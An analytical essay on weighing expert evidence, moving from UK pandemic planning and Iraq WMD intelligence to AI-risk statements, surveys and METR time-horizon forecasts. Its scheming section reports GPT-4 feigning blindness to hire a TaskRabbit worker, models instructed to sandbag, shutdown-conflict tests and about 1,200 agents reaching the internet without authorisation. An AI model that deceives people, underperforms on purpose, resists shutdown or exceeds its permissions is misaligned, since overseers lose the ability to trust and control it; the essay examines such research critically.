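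Part of Hallett's explanation is that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. In her account, advisers also lacked the freedom to dissent, and groupthink often weakened their advice. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK governments poor pandemic response* quotes her calling this a "systemic flaw" that applied to officials, experts and ministers.

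An unchecked belief can last for years. Official risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly mentioned a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans for SARS or MERS from two health agencies. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

### Whether the beliefs were reasonable at the time

Defenders of the American agencies ask how anyone in 2002 could have concluded that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons. He had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and obstructed their work. Only a few of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to end the programmes. The WMD Commission accepts much of this defence and calls the original hypothesis that he had such weapons "not unreasonable". But AP's *Senate report* quotes Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate committee, calling the agencies' assessments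 unreasonable as well as wrong.

Both verdicts can be right, because the agencies' claim changed. In the late 1990s they wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons, which its history supported. In 2002 they wrote with "high confidence" that Iraq had them, and the main new evidence came from Curveball. An agency that had kept the earlier wording would still have suspected Iraq, and its readers would have known how little evidence the agency had.

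British planners have a similar defence, because experts across the Western world advised that flu was the largest predictable threat, and it still is. Hallett thinks it was understandable to put flu first, and agrees with two expert witnesses that nobody could expect full preparation for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, said the unit lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. But Hallett rejects the claim that Covid-19 was unforeseeable, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. One of her witnesses called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020, though he said so in 2023. Large-scale contact tracing would have helped against many diseases, so planners did not need to predict the right one.

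### Challenge teams and their record

Hallett recommends that British governments regularly use "red teams", groups of outsiders who look for weaknesses in official evidence, policies and advice. She also wants planners to consider a wider range of scenarios, reassess their strategy at least every three years and take advice from a new independent body. The UK government announced a review of national resilience in July 2024 and said it would consider the Inquiry's recommendations.

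There is little evidence that challenge teams work. American agencies had formal procedures for questioning assumptions before the Iraq war, but the Senate committee found that they had not used them. Informal challenges failed too. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA manager argued that nobody should rely on Curveball. The official who had called the meeting sided with an analyst who defended Curveball, because he regarded her as the "master" of the case. In Britain, an official review raised concerns about worst-case scenarios in 2010, and from 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser pressed for more attention to preventing emergencies. Officials in both countries heard objections but did not have to act on them.

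A challenge team may also be the wrong remedy if analysts were under political pressure, because a team that reported to the same officials might face the same pressure. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift in the October 2002 estimate suggests but does not prove undue influence. Carnegie's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that nobody could judge the commission's proposals until someone had fully examined the White House's role.

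Outside review has had some success. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first external review of Britain's risk assessment and recommended using several scenarios for each risk. The government included broader pandemic scenarios in its next edition, although by then Covid-19 had already shown the need for them.

The reports about African uranium are a stronger example. American agencies could have examined the documents behind those reports starting in October 2002, but they did not check them for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency identified the documents as forgeries as soon as it received copies. One dated a meeting Wednesday 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The inspectors succeeded because they had the documents themselves. A challenge team that saw only the written reports from Curveball might have found them as plausible as the CIA's analysts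 did.

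## Joint statements, surveys and the International AI Safety Report

Most people cannot check claims about advanced AI directly, so they look at statements signed by experts, reviews commissioned by governments, and surveys. The value of this evidence depends on who took part, how they came to do so, and exactly what they agreed to.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun for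 their work on neural networks, also signed, but LeCun did not.

A petition lists only people who agree with it, so it doesn't show how many experts refused to sign or never heard of it. The signers can also hold very different beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign the same statement as someone who puts it at 50%. Field notes that estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (LeCun).

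The signatures showed that the worry had spread beyond a small group. The AI professor David Krueger told the news publication Transformer (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*) that until quite recently most academics had dismissed such concerns as "very fringe". That was harder to do after May 2023. But the signatures did not show that the worry was correct, and the statement contained no argument or data that a doubter could examine.

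### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 20 others published a much more specific warning. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the argument. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems today. If AI could do their work, a developer could run many copies and add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those copies would help build better successors, which would speed up the work again. The authors call the result an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less.

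Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort (*r*). If *r* is above 1, each round of progress comes faster than the last. The Chinese journalist 董 (2026) reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that the authors cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and such returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

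The authors call this far from certain and list things that could prevent it, such as limited computing power, slow training runs and tasks that resist automation (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). They agree that it is possible and that governments should prepare by placing auditors inside AI companies and developing ways to slow or stop the work.

Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme. Several work for competing companies. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley, is also Meta's vice-president of AI research. LeCun again took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia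 va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

Agreement among people at competing companies deserves some weight, especially when they ask for rules that would restrict their own employers. Pachocki and Clark can also see results that their companies have not published. But Transformer argues that AI companies use talk of catastrophe to present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology first. If so, company scientists might have signed whether or not the danger was real, and by Goldman's test their signatures would add little evidence of danger.

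Some of the paper's main figures also come from a single company, Anthropic. It reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026, and that the share of its research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

Other researchers disagree about what such trends mean. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in the labs as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found people at the labs and academics divided over explosive growth. In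 a 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, 53% thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

### How many opinions 22 authors provide

The formula for the effective number of opinions gives a rough estimate of how much independent information the 22 signatures provide. Suppose each author had privately estimated some quantity, such as how much faster AI research would go if machines did all of it. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the 22 estimates would carry as much information as 7.1 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3 they would be equivalent to 3.0, and at 0.6 to 1.6. Estimates from five people whose errors had a correlation of 0.05 would be equivalent to 4.2 independent ones, more than those from the 22 authors at 0.3.

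These correlations are assumptions. Nobody has measured the real correlation for this paper or any other joint statement on AI risk, and it probably varies from claim to claim. It must be close to 1 for the Anthropic figures, since every author relies on the same measurements. It may be much lower on whether research will keep producing results, because the authors include an economist, Anton Korinek, and a philosopher, Hilary Greaves, who were trained to look for different mistakes than a computer scientist would.

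A joint paper also omits the individual estimates that the formula requires. Co-authors settle on wording they can all accept, so readers cannot see whether one thinks an explosion is 5% likely and another 80%. Publishing each author's probability alongside the shared text would take little effort and give readers more information than additional signatures would.

Treating these statements as separate warnings also counts some people more than once. Hinton, Bengio and Song signed the 2023 statement and co-wrote the 2026 paper. In October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

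### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit in 2023. The second full edition came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it poses and how well known safeguards work. More than 30 countries, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, nominated people to an advisory panel, and UK AISI provides the secretariat.

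Choosing people this way brings in more disagreement than a petition does. The advisers to the first edition, published in January 2025, included both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for doubting predictions of imminent superintelligence. The writers did not have to agree on how likely a disaster is. The report recorded that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

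The report's contributors agreed on a description of the evidence, including where it is thin, and made no policy recommendations. The report therefore supports a weaker conclusion than a headline about 100 experts warning of disaster would suggest. A good review can correct misconceptions about the research, but it cannot replace experiments that nobody has done. Much of what is known about the newest models also comes from their developers.

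### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Surveys and structured debates can record disagreement that a joint text hides. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, along with 89 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read other teams' arguments. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and persuasive explanations.

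After months of debate, neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters had moved far towards the other group's view. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

How participants entered the tournament may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, a charitable movement that regards AI as one of the world's most serious dangers. Some experts may have joined because they were already worried, and others may have become worried after joining. Either way, the median expert's 3% comes from a group in which the movement was heavily represented.

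In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical for eight weeks of reading and argument, to find out why the two sides still disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the best ones they found would have closed only a small part of the gap. The two groups' estimates of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. Much of their dispute was about how soon AI would become dangerous and how much evidence someone needs before believing in a drastic change.

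People who disagree can still be wrong in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-level scores in July 2025. Both forecasts were years too late, so their average would have been too.

### What surveys and interviews found

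Field's survey shows how much the apparent consensus depends on the question asked. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
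|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

If the same people answered the first two questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a person can think that a danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it. But an advocate could cite the 77% as proof of consensus, and a sceptic the 43% as proof against it.

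Safety researchers gave very different answers from everyone else, but they made up only 9% of the sample, at most ten people. Field recruited most of them through a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. With a response rate of about 10%, the other groups may not represent their fields either. People already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Causation may also run the other way, because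 people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave respondents short passages to read, some of which contained arguments about the danger, and their opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

Safety researchers agree less than their averages in Field's table imply. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of the non-profit FAR.AI. He looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped found the field and is among its most pessimistic groups. Even without MIRI's views, McLean found the field more divided than an outsider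 might suppose.

Seven of McLean's 17 interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be a modified version of today's language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean did not discuss every topic with everyone, so the rest did not necessarily hold a middle position. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected general intelligence to grow out of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He wondered whether the field was making the same mistake with language models. When McLean asked what the safety movement had got wrong, common answers included insularity and too little independent thought.

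The studies of this disagreement also involve some of the same people. McLean interviewed Krueger, who later co-wrote, with Field, the study based on 25 interviews. McLean also interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, whose name is on the workshop report by Toner and colleagues. The studies therefore do not come from separate research communities, though the overlap does not discredit them, and all of them found real divisions.

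### The comparison between AI scheming and ape language

Some of the most alarming evidence that experts cite comes from experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises this research and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The twelve people who wrote the paper all worked at a safety institute, UK AISI.

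Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a phrase she had invented. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar success with a chimp called Nim. He recorded every session and counted the signs. The videos showed that trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim to make the signs they hoped to see. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated demands for an orange. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published his results.

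Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming similarly relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, rests on vague theories and exaggerates its conclusions. In one famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In another experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models could hide their abilities from evaluators, but a model that was only following instructions would have done the same.

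They propose using harmless versions of such tests as controls. A model given two conflicting instructions, one of them to shut itself down, may sometimes keep running. A model may waver just as often when it is asked to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, which nobody would consider a threat to humanity.

Summerfield and colleagues also write that a "small set of overlapping authors" produced most of the papers and belong to a close community which has argued that very powerful AI could arrive soon. They see a constant risk of groupthink. If they are right, ten papers that report scheming provide less evidence than ten independent experiments would, because the same people chose the scenarios and decided what counted as scheming. But they do not count the shared authorships, so the size of the effect is unknown. They credit the field with high standards for releasing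 data and code, which lets outsiders repeat the work.

None of the main papers appeared to have been through formal peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very slow for work on the newest models. Transformer's article repeats the warning about overlapping authors and discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the research in question.

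A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers published a reply accepting much of the criticism. He agreed that measuring how often a model misbehaves requires good controls, but thought they mattered less when the aim is to find flaws. If a developer claims that a model always follows its rules, one counterexample refutes the claim, however artificial the situation. He also defended words such as "deceive", arguing that a model can play a character with beliefs and aims, and that users mostly deal with that character. He did not discuss the overlap in authorship between the papers, of which his own four are an example.

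By 2026 there was also evidence of models breaking rules outside staged scenarios. The September 2026 paper cites an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents reached the internet without authorisation. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which had caused no known harm. It is harder to establish whether any of these models were scheming, because an agent can break a rule by pursuing its assigned task too aggressively, without concealing any goal of its own.

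## Short AI timelines and the measurements behind them

An intelligence explosion is an urgent problem only if AI can soon take over AI research. People with *short timelines* think AI will probably be able to do this, or most expert work, within a few years. Their belief affects nearly every plan for managing AI, because a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate, for example, would be little use if the danger arrived in two.

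### Who expects what, and when

Organisations rarely forecast the same thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, extends a trend: if it holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI has a target. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

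The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. UK AISI reports rapid progress in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but says its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular level of ability.

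| Organisation | What it expects or aims for | Date given | Statement made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that does tasks of several weeks, if the trend holds | 2027 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher | March 2028 | Reported in November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | November 2026 |
| UK AISI | Continued fast progress, if current rates persist | None | May 2026 |

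A funder such as Coefficient Giving, or a government, may also act on short timelines without publishing a date. In that case, its spending is the best clue to what it expects.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It used a demanding definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

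The strict definition explains little of the gap, because Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which is close to what the institute asked about. The institute's panel answered before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast in November, but a few months of new evidence would have to be very strong to close a gap of two decades.

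The median forecast on the website Metaculus for the arrival of "weakly general" AI moved later between 2025 and 2026. In late July 2026 it was August 2028, and the median for a stricter definition was October 2032. LeCun rejects the premise behind most short timelines, that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of these models, denied in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

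### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the case for short timelines has come from a single measurement, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

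1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current set has 228, some lasting a second and others more than 20 hours.

2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

3. An AI model attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

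4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. Groups of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that a large group does not dominate.

5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

6. METR repeats this for many models, plots their horizons against their release dates, and works out how long the horizon takes to double.

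The curve in the fourth step has a simple form. If *t* is the length of the task, *h* the 50% horizon and β a number that sets how steeply the curve falls, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

When the task length *t* equals the model's horizon *h*, the chance of success is one half. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 1, it should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

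A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The model may finish those tasks much faster, so the figure is not the time it spends working alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was little more than one hour. One of the main researchers behind the original work wrote in a note from METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

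### One data set behind several estimates

In spring 2026 three organisations using METR's results published nearly the same estimate of how fast AI was improving at software tasks. UK AISI gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave 4 and 4.5 months, and Anthropic gave roughly 4 months.

AISI says in a footnote that it fitted its own trend to METR's 80% horizons for leading models since late 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Anthropic also names METR's measure in a footnote. All three disclose the source, but a reader who sees the number in all three places could easily treat it as three separate pieces of evidence.

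METR's estimate of the doubling time also depends on the starting year. Its January update (METR, 2026) gave 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Only the estimate since 2023 is close to four months, and the estimate since 2024 is less than half the one since 2019.

| Estimate | Whose test results | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | METR | 6.5 |
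| METR, since 2023 | METR | 4.3 |
| METR, since 2024 | METR | 2.9 |
| UK AISI, software | METR | 4.2 |
| AI Futures Project | METR | 4 and 4.5 |
| Anthropic | METR | about 4 |
| UK AISI, cyber tasks | UK AISI | 4.7 |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks | Lyptus Research | 5.7 |
| WeirdML | WeirdML | about 5 |

The last three rows add new data. AISI wrote its own cybersecurity tasks, timed human experts on more than a third of them and asked experts to estimate the rest. In November 2025 it found a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since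 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different benchmark but had language models estimate the human times, so its results may reflect the models' errors about how long tasks take people.

That leaves four sets of test results. All four find that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles within months. This agreement is informative because AISI's or Lyptus's results could have contradicted METR's. But all four measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and they test many of the same AI models. If human hours are a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI, all four share that flaw. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the four would provide about as much information as two independent estimates, by Clemen and Winkler's formula.

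METR also now runs its tests on Inspect, software that AISI developed, so a fault in Inspect could affect both organisations' results. METR checked for such a fault by running three models on both its old system and Inspect. The time horizons barely changed, and for OpenAI's o3 they were 116 minutes on one system and 119 on the other.

### How an error would spread

METR found a mistake in its time horizon calculation and corrected it on 3 March 2026. The old method penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this moved the point where the curve crosses 50%, which sets the horizon, towards longer tasks. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained in an analysis later that month. Work that used the old figures had the same error.

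The same analysis tried other reasonable methods. Most of them lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on the list.

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Treating every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that METR had made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
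| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, a model that did better on short tasks would get a lower score, which looks absurd. This happens because unexpected failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. The adjustment for human times is very uncertain, but the reason for it is sound. Four in five of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and with errors that large, the tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated.

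METR says such alternatives generally stay inside its published margin of error, which is often a factor of two in each direction. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and people have completed timed runs of just five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) also reports that the best models succeed at almost every task even in this enlarged set.

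Critics had raised the shortage of long tasks earlier. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where the original set had only 14 tasks. Replying to another critic in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's authors said they had made about as few tasks as would give acceptable error bars. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks were contrived and that the people sampled were a small, biased group drawn from the researchers' peers. METR had been open about the first problem. The article also argues that experts accepted the graph too easily because it supported what many of them already believed.

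Changing the test tasks can change the measured trend even if the AI models stay the same. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This steepened the trend, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty.

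That revision affected forecasts within weeks. The AI Futures Project listed METR's faster trend first among its reasons for shortening its doubling time from 5.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The revised tasks were only part of the reason for the changes, because new models had also beaten the forecasters' expectations. *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the same update as suggesting a median of three years until AGI, but expected the pace to slow.

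Errors in the doubling time affect the predicted date much more than errors in the measured horizon. At a doubling time of four months, a horizon that is 20% too high brings the date forward by less than six weeks. Even if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes, the delay is under five months. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, which is two and a half years at four months each but more than four years at seven months each.

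Forecasters must also decide how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called the reliance on such a choice a huge weakness of the method and doubted whether any finite horizon would mark the arrival of an automated coder.

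*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis, estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the rapid growth in horizons after 2023 may be a poor guide to how fast models will improve on longer tasks.

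### Evidence from outside the time-horizon tests

The AI Futures Project added two other methods in August 2026, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading labs and the other extrapolating the labs' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo much the same date for an automated coder, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the key numbers for all three methods. His sources for the speed-up included a survey of Anthropic's staff, a METR study of developers and a colleague's private estimate. He and his co-authors concede that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results. The revenue method is more independent, because customers' spending on AI doesn't depend on METR's test results, but it still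 requires a guess about how much revenue a lab would have when its AI can replace its engineers.

The AI Futures Project also compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario, and in April judged that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centre construction, and that the measured speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project replied that labs' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction.

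Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures progress differently, by combining scores from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. It found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch's result supports METR's finding that progress sped up, and is based on a much wider range of tests. The index can't be used to predict when an AI could run a research laboratory, because nobody knows what score such an AI would have.

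The evidence that moved most forecasters in late 2026 came from inside Anthropic. From August to October, a small METR team studied the company's records, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

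The estimate is rough, and METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The central figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which covers tasks that are easy to check. METR warns that this might exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that analyses of the benchmarks range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

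Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. The public data leave more room for doubt. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

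METR's report led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast within five days. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from adjusting their model to match METR's estimate. Another method extended Anthropic's chart of the share of its research that AI could do. Several of these methods will be wrong together if conditions inside Anthropic are unusual or METR misread them.

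Some people accepted the report but not the forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why so many people needed METR's visit before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. A reasonable answer is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and might have gained from appearing to move fast, so an outside team's opinion provided information that the company's own claims did not.

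In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. In September he had read the company's figures on real research tasks as flat, but later figures showed growth. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He relies little on evidence from Anthropic, because it has not released similar data.

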